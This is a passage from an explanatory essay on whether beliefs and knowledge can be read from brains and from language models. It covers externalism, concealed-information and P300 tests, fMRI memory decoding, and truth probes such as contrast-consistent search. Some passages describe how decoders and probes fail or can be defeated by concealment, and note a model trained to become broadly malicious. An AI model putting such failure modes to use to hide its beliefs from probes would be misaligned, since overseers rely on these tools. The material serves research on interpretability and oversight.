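Burge's example applies to far more beliefs, because people only partly understand many of the words they use. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still have beliefs about elms, as long as there are experts who can tell them apart. Putnam called this reliance on experts the division of linguistic labour. A perfect scan of the non-expert's brain might contain nothing that distinguishes elms from beeches.

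A decoder trained on Oscar and his neighbours would wrongly report that his double believes water is wet. This is not a practical problem for people who scan hospital patients, because the patients and the people who supplied the training data live on the same planet and mostly speak the same language. When the researchers labelled the scans with English words, they supplied the facts about the environment without noticing.

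### Why knowledge depends on more than the brain

Whether someone knows something can depend on a change in their environment as small as a colleague moving a coffee mug, as in the earlier example. Even if two people have identical brains and the same true belief, one of them may lack knowledge. Suppose they glance at similar clocks in similar rooms, and both correctly conclude that it is three o'clock. If one clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, the person looking at it was right by luck, and on most accounts only the other person knows the time.

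The usual conclusion is that knowledge is only partly mental, because it combines a belief in the mind with facts outside it. Timothy Williamson rejected this in 2000, arguing that knowing is a mental state in its own right. A person can see that it is raining only if it is raining, and can remember that they locked the door only if they did. Knowing, in his view, is the most general mental state that requires something to be true in this way. If Putnam and Burge are right, ordinary beliefs also depend on the environment, so that dependence is no reason to deny that knowledge is mental.

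Williamson also argued that knowledge explains behaviour better than true belief does. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, at great risk, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had merely believed this because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was really in a drawer, his belief would still have been true, but he would probably have looked under the bed and left. Critics reply that the burglar's other beliefs and his reasons for them could explain his persistence just as well. The dispute matters little for decoding, because on either view a brain recording alone cannot establish knowledge.

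### Narrow content

One response to Twin Earth is that Oscar and his double both think that the clear, drinkable liquid around them is wet, and both will reach for a glass of it when thirsty. This shared content, which depends only on internal states, is called narrow content. Chalmers believes that every mental state has narrow content as well as wide content, which depends on the environment. He suggests that people interpreting an AI model could often use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water" without losing much.

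Narrow content seems to be what we need to predict behaviour, since Oscar and his double behave in the same way, but it is harder to say exactly what narrow content is. The words "clear" and "liquid" in the description have wide contents of their own, and Burge's argument can be repeated for each of them. There is also a problem with the patient's case. If his narrow belief was that he had an ailment of the kind people around him call arthritis, that may not be the belief he expressed to the doctor.

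Chalmers also considers giving the interpreter facts about the environment. This is probably the better reply where those facts are available. A decoder doesn't have to work from activations alone, and researchers usually know what a model has read and which tools it has used. But they may not know in advance which facts matter, and some may be impossible to find out. As a compromise, Chalmers suggests using the facts where they are available and narrower descriptions otherwise.

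### Information and function

Putnam and Burge showed that surroundings affect what a state means, but they did not explain how a state comes to be about one thing rather than another. Fred Dretske approached this question through information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. By his definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, information in this sense can never be false, but beliefs often are. Dretske therefore tied what a state represents to the information it carried while the person was learning. Other philosophers require only that the state make something more probable, which is closer to what a probe measures.

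False beliefs are a problem for causal theories too. If a thought is about whatever causes it, and a mule painted with stripes makes someone think "zebra", the thought might seem to be about zebras or painted mules. Jerry Fodor answered that the mule has this effect only because zebras do, while zebras would still cause the thought if nobody ever painted a mule.

Ruth Millikan instead explained a state's meaning by its function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Similarly, a representation can be false when it fails to do what evolution or learning selected it to do. The standard example is a state that occurs in a toad's brain when something small and dark moves past. Toads with this state caught more flies and so left more descendants. If the toad snaps at a pellet that an experimenter has thrown,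 the state has falsely represented the pellet as a fly.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the toad's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things, since these nearly always occurred together in the toad's past. Nicholas Shea proposed in 2018 that an internal state represents a thing if its correlation with that thing, or its structural resemblance to it, helps explain how the system succeeds at its job. This combines evidence from decoding with evidence from interventions, because a correlation helps explain the system's success only if the system uses it.

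If an internal state's function depends on history, no recording of the present can settle its content. Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, produced an exact physical copy of him. On Millikan's theory, this creature has no beliefs when it first appears, because nothing in it has been selected for anything, although it would walk to Davidson's house and greet his friends. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Shea's theory is somewhat less strict, since it allows functions to come from learning and from helping a system to survive, but the creature would still have no beliefs at first.

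### Towers, or text about towers

Chalmers sorts the conditions that theories propose for an internal state's meaning into two kinds. Information conditions concern what tends to cause the state, and use conditions concern its effects. Probing relies on information, while changing activations to see what happens relies on use. He thinks neither kind is enough on its own, because information works less well for abstract ideas such as democracy than for perception, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

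Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions that the main theories set for an internal state to have meaning. Their chief example is a 2022 study of Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to suit the new board. So the states carried information about the board, and the model used it. Goldstein and Levinstein add that training resembles natural selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors.

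As in the Twin Earth thought experiment, suppose another model learned from identical lists of moves, but the moves came from a different game, in which players switch coloured lights on and off according to the same rules. If the two models had the same starting weights and training, their activations would be identical. An externalist could say that one model represents discs and the other lights. Someone who prefers narrow content would say that both represent a grid of 64 places, each in one of three conditions, and that this is all anyone needs to predict their moves.

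Critics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that when a model is trained only on text, nothing connects its words to the world. They compare such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the people at either end without having seen the things they discuss. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes activations in the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the activations. They also note that the objection does not apply to models that process images, which now include most leading models.

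The reply makes it plausible that activations can be about cats, but the problem from the toad example remains. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and tracking the world often helps with that. But where people commonly write something false, a state that tracked what people write would predict the text better than one that tracked the truth. Unless its training examples included popular errors, a probe meant to detect truth could pick up what people commonly write instead, much as it could pick up familiarity.

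In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein thought it was still unclear whether language models had beliefs in addition to representations. Their main worry was that small changes in wording could make a model behave very differently, which is a problem for any view that beliefs guide action. The evidence for beliefs has since improved. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief could predict how the most capable models would answer many differently framed questions. An interpretationist should find this more persuasive than any result from a probe.

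People who doubt that models have minds can still use most of this work. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

### Whose belief it is

Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that a model's instability might be less of a problem if each conversation involved a separate agent. One conversation could have the goal of winning at chess and another no interest in chess at all. A reading from a model's activations would then reveal what that agent believes, and not necessarily anything about the others. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates:

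- **The trained model.** Its weights stay the same in every conversation. But if a user tells a chatbot her name, only the conversation in which she said it contains that information.
- **The hardware.** A single chip may process many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas.
- **The virtual instance.** This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
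- **The thread.** This is the whole conversation, even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

Chalmers favours the thread, but Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, because a new model that takes over a conversation cannot use the old one's internal states and has to reread the conversation and form its own. Their example is the couplet in which Claude plans to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

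The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the impression of a lasting conversational partner is an illusion, even for a virtual instance, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores internal results for every token and consults them later through attention. But they also say that the same model can rebuild nearly identical results from the transcript, so Birch could reasonably ask how much the stored results add to it.

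In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They altered the model's stored states for its own earlier words but left the text unchanged. When they asked Qwen who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times after it. The stored states can therefore affect what a model says about itself even when the transcript stays the same, though they describe the results as preliminary.

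That conversation also shows why Beckmann and Butlin take personas seriously as candidates for being minds. On one version of this view, a mind lasts only as long as a single persona is active in a conversation, so Qwen's drift replaced one mind with another. On a second version, a persona is the same mind in every conversation with that model. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who are interpretationists, instead predict an instance's behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to achieve whatever goals its prompt specifies. Beckmann and Butlin think this approach misses personas that nobody explicitly asked for, such as the one Qwen drifted into.

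One objection is that people survive changes of character. After an iron rod passed through Phineas Gage's skull, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but they did not think someone else had taken over his body. A new persona also has access to what the model stored under the old one, much as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that this is a real weakness of the view, and they do not choose between personas and virtual instances.

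A decoder may give different answers about different personas, whatever we call a mind. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that the direction encoding whether a model represents a claim as true depends on the persona. If a probe for this direction marks a denial as false, the denial may be false only according to the persona speaking. But not every persona has beliefs of its own. In other work they cite, models that convincingly played historical figures kept largely the same representations of what is true, while training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations.

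A model's beliefs can also differ between runs, even when its persona stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a question, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one run still usually helped to predict the answers in another. But to find out what a model believes about such a question, a researcher may have to read its activations in several runs and report the spread.

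## Reading knowledge from the human brain

Police investigating a murder usually know some facts that a brain recording does not contain, such as what weapon the killer used and where the body lay, and they want to find out whether a suspect knows them too. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have tested for this knowledge by measuring how a suspect's body or brain reacts to details that only the culprit, the police and any witnesses should recognise.

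### The concealed information test

Suppose someone has stolen a ring. An examiner shows a suspect the word "ring" several times, mixed in with the names of other valuables, such as "watch" and "necklace". An innocent person has no reason to find "ring" special, but the thief should react to it more strongly than to the other words. Psychologists call this the concealed information test. Unlike a lie detector, it tests for recognition, so the suspect's answers hardly matter.

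Early versions of the Concealed Information Test measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes an experiment by David Lykken in which some volunteers committed mock crimes and others did not. The test correctly classified 88% of the "guilty" volunteers and all of the innocent ones.

Since the late 1980s, researchers have also used EEG. When people see something that is both rare and meaningful to them, the voltage over the top and back of the head becomes more positive, starting about 300 milliseconds later. This change, called the P300, is too small to pick out reliably from a single trial, so examiners average many trials. In the standard test, as described in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024), the ring is the "probe" and the other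 valuables are "irrelevants". The examiner also tells the suspect to watch for one more item, the "target", and to press a different button when it appears. Everyone should produce a P300 to the target, so if a suspect doesn't, something is wrong with the recording or the suspect isn't paying attention.

To reach a decision about one person, examiners usually rely on a procedure called bootstrapping:

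1. Draw a random sample from the person's recorded responses to the probe, putting each response back after drawing it, and average the sample.
2. Do the same with the responses to the irrelevants.
3. Note whether the probe produced the larger P300.
4. Repeat many times and count how often it did.

If the probe wins at least 90% of the time, a common threshold, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises the ring. Some examiners set a separate threshold for concluding that the suspect does not recognise it, and treat anything in between as inconclusive. A result of 93% means that the difference is large compared with the variation between trials, not that there is a 93% chance that the suspect stole the ring.

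An innocent person may also react to a probe for reasons unrelated to the crime. Rissman and Murphy imagine a case in which someone has beaten a victim with a baseball bat, and the examiner shows a suspect a bat, a tyre iron, a metal candlestick and a brick. The bat might stand out to an innocent suspect because it is the only wooden object and the only piece of sports equipment, or because the suspect played baseball as a child. Asking about other details of the crime helps, but showing the same items fifty times doesn't, because the bat will stand out every time. If each question has five items, an innocent person who reacts at random has a one in five chance of reacting most to the right item on one question, but only a 1 in 125 chance of doing so on three unrelated questions. Most P300 experiments, however, ask only one question.

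### Accuracy in the laboratory

Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, combined 54 sets of results from laboratory experiments. They measured accuracy by d, the gap between the average scores of people with and without the knowledge, divided by the spread of scores within a group. It converts to AUROC by the formula

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The overall d was 1.59, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Tests on personal items such as a volunteer's own name did better, with a d of 1.95 and an AUROC of 0.92. Mock crimes, which are closer to what the police need, gave 1.11 and 0.78, though differences in procedure may account for some of the gap.

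With an AUROC of 0.78, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of innocent people will miss about 57% of guilty ones, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Results also vary between experiments, and Knappe and colleagues estimate that a new one could plausibly have a true d anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87, or an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.98. In *P300-based memory detection applied to a mock terrorism scenario* (2026), the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 depending on which item the volunteers saw.

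Many of the 54 experiments had no innocent participants, so the researchers simulated them by drawing random numbers. This method doesn't account for innocent people who recognize an item for personal reasons, such as having played baseball. Knappe and colleagues also left out experiments in which innocent participants knew details of the crime, which matters a good deal in practice. Rissman and Murphy describe one such experiment, in which some volunteers were told to steal a "ring" but did not go through with it. The test could hardly tell them from the volunteers who had stolen it. An innocent suspect who has read about a crime in a newspaper, or heard about it from a detective, might fail the test for the same reason.

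Other experiments are more encouraging. Students who "stole" an exam from a professor's mailbox were as easy to detect a month later as on the same day. In another study, volunteers wore a small camera for a day, and the next day researchers tested them on words for things they had done, such as "grocery store". The P300 perfectly separated 12 of these volunteers from 12 people who had no connection with the events. But the words referred to activities that the volunteers should have noticed, whereas a burglar who grabs jewellery in the dark may never form a memory of a particular ring.

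### Police work and brain fingerprinting

All the experiments that Knappe and colleagues analysed took place in laboratories, mostly with healthy students. Real suspects more often have depression, addictions or cognitive impairments, which can alter the P300, and they have far more at stake. Researchers also struggle to establish the ground truth in real cases, because a confession may be false and a conviction may depend partly on the test.

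According to *The Concealed Information Test in the Laboratory Versus Japanese Field Practice* (2015), Japan is the only country that uses the test on a large scale in criminal investigations, and its police design and analyse it differently from laboratory researchers. Most field experience comes from older measures such as skin conductance, not EEG. *Validity of the Concealed Information Test in realistic contexts* (Elaad, 2012) reviewed earlier field studies and found relatively high false-negative rates, meaning that the test often missed people who had the knowledge.

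Lawrence Farwell, who founded a company to develop what he calls brain fingerprinting, claims much better results. His method uses the P300 together with a related brain response. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reported 76 tests without an error. Some tests concerned real felonies, and others looked for knowledge specific to FBI agents or explosives experts. Some participants could win $100,000 by beating the test. Even if the reported results are accurate, 76 tests without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

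Other specialists question Farwell's studies, all of which showed 100% accuracy. In *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012) called his earlier review misleading about the scientific status of the technique. One of them, Emanuel Donchin, had published an influential P300 study with Farwell in 1991. Rissman and Murphy also report complaints that Farwell's publications describe the scoring too vaguely for anyone else to repeat it and that he selects which results to report. Without an independent replication, the error rate of zero deserves little weight.

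Courts have occasionally considered such evidence anyway. In 2001, an Iowa judge admitted a brain fingerprinting test of Terry Harrington, who was challenging his conviction for a murder 23 years earlier. The test suggested that he recognised details of his alibi but not of the murder. The missing response to the murder was weak evidence, since people can forget such details in 23 years. A higher court later freed him without relying on the test, after a key witness had withdrawn his testimony. In India, a judge in a 2008 murder trial relied heavily on a different EEG method, which plays sentences about the crime to a silent suspect. A higher court soon overturned the verdict. Indian investigators have used the method in hundreds of cases, although it has not had rigorous peer review.

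### Faces that feel familiar

An EEG test shows whether something stands out to a suspect. fMRI can distinguish more kinds of memory. *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states* (Rissman, Greely and Wagner, 2010) used it to separate having seen a face from feeling that one has, although the two usually go together.

Sixteen volunteers memorised about 200 faces. An hour later, in the scanner, they looked at 400 faces, half of them new, and said whether they remembered each one and how confident they were. They were right 71% of the time. Their mistakes were informative because someone who calls a studied face new has seen it before but doesn't feel that they remember it. The researchers trained linear decoders on the scans and tested them on several comparisons.

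| Faces compared | What differs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Studied faces called old, and new faces called new | Feeling and fact | 0.83 |
| Studied faces called old, and studied faces called new | Feeling | 0.75 |
| New faces called old, and new faces called new | Feeling | 0.70 |
| Studied and new faces, both called old with low confidence | Fact | 0.59 |
| Studied and new faces, both called new with low confidence | Fact | 0.51 |

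The decoders detected whether a face felt familiar much more accurately than whether the volunteer had seen it. The table slightly overstates the difference, because people made so few confident mistakes that the researchers could test the last two comparisons only on hesitant answers. When they also restricted the comparisons of how familiar a face felt to hesitant answers, the AUROCs fell to 0.67 and 0.66. Those are still higher than the 0.59 and 0.51 for the last two comparisons, and Rissman and colleagues suspect that even the 0.59 may reflect small differences in how familiar the faces felt.

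In a second experiment, seven new volunteers rated faces for attractiveness and later, in the scanner, judged whether each face was male or female. Nobody had asked them to remember anything. The decoder's AUROC for telling studied faces from new ones was 0.56 during the male-or-female task, not reliably above chance, but it rose to 0.71 when the same people started making memory judgements. Averaged over many trials, responses in some visual areas were weaker to studied faces than to new ones during the male-or-female task. The brain had evidently kept some trace of the studied faces, but it was too weak and variable for the decoder to use on single faces.

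So these scans mostly reveal what seems familiar to a person. If an eyewitness sincerely picks the wrong man from a line-up, a decoder of this kind will probably show that she recognises him. It has detected something close to a belief, but knowledge requires truth, so somebody still has to establish whether she saw him.

In 2016, Rissman, Chow and colleagues tested richer memories. Volunteers wore cameras around their necks for three weeks, then looked at photographs from their own lives and other people's while being scanned. According to Rissman and Murphy, a decoder distinguished events that people recognised as their own from events they correctly called someone else's 91% of the time. A decoder trained on the 2010 face data also predicted people's judgements about the photographs more than two-thirds of the time, so it had learned something more general than how brains respond to faces.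 But the volunteers made too few mistakes for the researchers to test whether a decoder could detect a false memory of an event.

### Concealment and second-hand knowledge

The volunteers in both studies were trying to answer honestly. In a 2015 experiment, researchers asked people to use a simple mental strategy to conceal which faces they recognised, and the fMRI decoder's average accuracy fell to chance. These participants had seen each face only twice, for two seconds at a time, and stronger memories might be harder to hide.

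EEG tests seem harder to defeat. In the results Knappe and colleagues collected, efforts to defeat the test greatly reduced accuracy under the original procedure but made little difference under a newer one, which shows the crime-related item and the target about a second apart. Much of the research on the newer procedure comes from the laboratory of its developer, Peter Rosenfeld. Rissman and Murphy knew of only one independent group that had tested it, which largely replicated the main findings but found some vulnerability to concealment. In the 2026 terrorism study, people who tried to suppress their memories produced slightly larger P300s than those who did not.

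The source of a memory is hard to identify even when people aren't hiding what they know. Rissman and Murphy describe an fMRI study in which some volunteers planned and carried out a mock theft, some only planned it, and others read about half of its details. Decoders could detect whether a person knew the details but could not reliably distinguish the three groups.

A 2018 study with wearable cameras suggests that brain activity may partly distinguish memories of lived events from knowledge gained in other ways. The day before the scan, volunteers previewed some of the photographs from their own and other people's lives. Activity in one network of brain regions better indicated whether a person had lived through an event, while activity in another better indicated whether they had previewed its photograph. But the volunteers were not trying to disguise a memory of a crime as something they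 had read.

### What students have learned

Some researchers have also tried to measure understanding of a subject, which involves more than recognising a fact about it. In *Decoding individual differences in STEM learning from functional MRI data* (2019), Cetron, Connolly and colleagues computed a "neural score" from people's brain activity during a task about concepts in physics and engineering. The score predicted how well individuals did on several tests of those concepts. In *Using the force* (2020), Cetron and colleagues showed photographs of real structures to engineering students and novices. When the engineering students thought about the forces acting on the structures, their brain patterns resembled one another's and differed from the novices'.

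Meshulam and colleagues (2021), in *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, scanned students taking an introductory computer science course and compared their brain activity with that of experts, who were graduate students in the field. Students whose patterns were closer to the experts' did better overall in the final exam. Each student also tended to do better on the concepts for which their match was closer. This second result is harder to attribute to some students being keener or cleverer than others, although easy concepts might produce both a close match and a good answer.

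These scores measure understanding only because the researchers compared students with people who understood the subject. If all the experts shared a misconception, a student who had absorbed it might score well. The scans are also a poor substitute for an exam, which costs less and which the researchers needed anyway to check their results. The scans may be more useful for studying how learning happens.

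### Knowing and reckless choices

Criminal law uses "knowledge" in a narrower sense. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American jurisdictions follow, a woman who carries drugs across a border acts knowingly if she is practically certain that they are in her suitcase, and recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they are. The difference can add years to a sentence, and in a killing it can decide whether a defendant is eligible for the death penalty. Yet in an earlier study, ordinary people confused the two categories about 45% of the time.

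Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, scanned 40 people while they decided whether to carry a suitcase through an imaginary checkpoint. Each trial showed one to five suitcases, one of which held contraband, and a volunteer who agreed would carry one at random. When there was only one suitcase, the volunteer knew it held contraband, and with five the chance was 20%. The chance of being searched varied from zero to 80%. Half the volunteers learned this chance before they saw the suitcases, and half learned it afterwards.

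For volunteers who already knew the chance of a search, a decoder distinguished one suitcase from five with an AUROC of 0.79 and was right 71% of the time. Only one in 200 decoders trained on shuffled labels did as well. When distinguishing one suitcase from two, the original decoder was right only 55% of the time, which could easily be chance. This failure matters because a jury would also find it hard to classify a defendant who thought there was an even chance she was carrying drugs.

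The decoder failed for the other volunteers. Its AUROC was 0.29 with five suitcases and below 0.4 with two, three or four. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks. That might explain scores near 0.5, which is chance level, but not scores consistently below it. These unexplained scores are also a reason to be less confident in the good result.

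Activity in visual areas was among the best signs of recklessness, perhaps because five suitcases fill more of a screen than one. The pictures alone cannot explain the decoder's success with the first group, though, because it failed with the second group, which saw the same pictures. People who already know the odds of a search may still look at the suitcases differently.

Vilares and colleagues warn against using these findings in court. Their volunteers knew the exact odds and faced no risk of prison, and the instructions referred to "valuable content" such as documents, never to contraband. The volunteers were also scanned as they made the choice, whereas a defendant would be scanned months or years after the crime, and nobody knows whether the earlier state of mind could be recovered. The decoder also did not provide an independent standard of what counts as knowing. To label the training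 scans, the researchers had to assume that someone who agrees to carry the only suitcase knows what is in it, a common-sense inference of the kind juries already make.

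## Reading belief and knowledge from language models

Much as Vilares and colleagues had to label their suitcase trials, AI researchers have to label the examples they use to train a probe for a language model's beliefs. They have usually chosen plainly true or plainly false statements and assumed that the model can tell which are which. This makes it easy to train a probe that scores well, but hard to tell whether the probe detects belief or something that usually accompanies it.

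### A probe for true statements

Azaria and Mitchell built an influential truth probe in 2023. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including the true statement "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and the false statement "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through a language model, saved an activation and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the statement was true. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains.

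Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for a larger model, a version of LLaMA with 33 billion weights. The probe was right between 69% and 88% of the time on the six topics. They then noticed that the statements rarely contained the word "not", and wrote negated versions of some of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

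| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Scientific facts, negated | None | 37–41% |
| Scientific facts, negated | About companies | 53–60% |
| Companies | None | 72–77% |
| Companies, negated | None | 43–56% |
| Companies, negated | About scientific facts | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have labeled each negated statement the same as the original and been right less than 20% of the time. The actual probes did better than that but mostly worse than guessing. Adding negated statements to the training data helped only a little, even though the probes had then also been trained on the original version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

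### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. People sometimes label statements wrongly, and for some questions nobody knows the right label. But if a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the negation as false, and researchers can check for that pattern without knowing which of the two is true. The method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

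1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−), and save an activation for each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
3. Fit a linear probe p that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

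L = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term, for confidence, penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero. The confidence term would not be enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by assigning 0 to every statement.

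| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show that the loss rewards extreme answers. Even if a model were only 60% confident that cats are mammals, the probe would get a lower loss by reporting 99%. Its output can therefore show at most which answer the model favours. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%.

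Across ten datasets and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the prompts began with several wrongly answered questions. One model, UnifiedQA, tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on the same model did not fall. This is roughly what we would expect if the method detected what the model represented as true rather than what it was about to write.

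But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though the loss was close to zero. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to identify the negated sentence. It gave affirmative sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones less than 0.04, regardless of which was true. The subtraction in step 2 should have prevented this, but evidently did not.

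Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe can answer p(x+) = 1 and p(x−) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The loss therefore cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects whether a question mentions a banana.

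The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead detected perfectly which word the researchers had added. In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

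The Alice result is a little less damaging than it looks, because the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and the model might reasonably have relied on them. That defense doesn't apply to the banana probes. Farquhar and colleagues also found that much simpler methods, which identify whatever varies most among the activations, gave similar results. So the original method seems to succeed when truth happens to be the most prominent difference between the texts, and the consistency requirement probably contributes little.

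Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, later used the method to test for consistency itself in 16 models. They used pairs of opposed claims, such as that women are effective leaders and that they are too emotional to lead, and measured how often a probe's scores implied that a model accepted both claims or rejected both. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse for the models that had separated the claims well, which suggests that those probes had been responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. However, one claim in each pair was harmful and the other was safe, so a probe could separate them by detecting offensiveness rather than what the model believes.

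### Better evidence for a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark made a stronger case that models represent truth. They used simple, unambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and included negated versions. A difference-of-means probe trained on statements about cities also worked on statements about other subjects. When they altered a model's activations along the probe's direction while the model was judging whether a statement was true, its judgments changed accordingly.

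Marks and Tegmark's probes probably did not rely on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the text alone, using affirmative and negated statements about cities. These classifiers scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, the same as guessing, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99% on two Llama models.

There is still some doubt about whether a model has one truth direction or several. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion weights. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities separated true from false almost perfectly on other affirmative sentences. On negated sentences its AUROC was close to zero, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true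 one. The probe had probably learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together. That would lead it to rank "The city of Paris is not in Australia" low even though the sentence is true, because the model had apparently not yet processed the "not" in its early layers. The same kind of probe handled negation well from the middle layers on.

This does not explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers. The failure might instead be due to their older model, more flexible probe or more varied sentences.

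Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A new probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but in a different direction. Probes also did badly on sums with three operations, possibly because the models had not worked out the answers. The researchers did not check whether the models could do these sums.

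Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before each statement changed the directions considerably and made probes trained on arithmetic work better on simple facts. Without such a question, a model may not evaluate whether the statement is true, leaving no judgment for a probe to detect.

### Why other properties look like truth

Training a truth probe requires statements that people can label with confidence, which severely restricts the data. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" as examples of claims that could not go in the training set. The remaining claims are settled and easy to check, and many other properties coincide with truth among such claims.

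Adding obscure truths to the data would expose a probe that detects familiarity, as in the earlier two-number example. But the researchers would have to look those truths up, so a probe that detects statements that are both true and easy to verify online would still pass. If they added facts from unpublished records, a probe that detects statements scientists would accept might still pass. Each addition rules out some alternatives to truth, but others always agree with truth on everything the researchers can label. Those alternatives may disagree with truth on exactly the disputed or unknown claims that people wanted the probe for.

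Mistakes in the labels make this worse. In Azaria and Mitchell's data, the claim that humans have five senses is labeled true, though it is a popular simplification. A probe for popular opinion would score better on that statement than a probe for truth.

Methods based on consistency have the same problem. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, is always 1, so "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test just as "true" does.

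Some of these alternatives are more likely than others. Representing what people commonly say would help a model predict text much more than representing a category such as "true and easy to verify online". Researchers could reasonably concentrate on the few alternatives that would help with prediction, of which popular belief is the most worrying.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), working at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* before anyone published the truth probes above. They imagined an AI system far more capable than any that existed.

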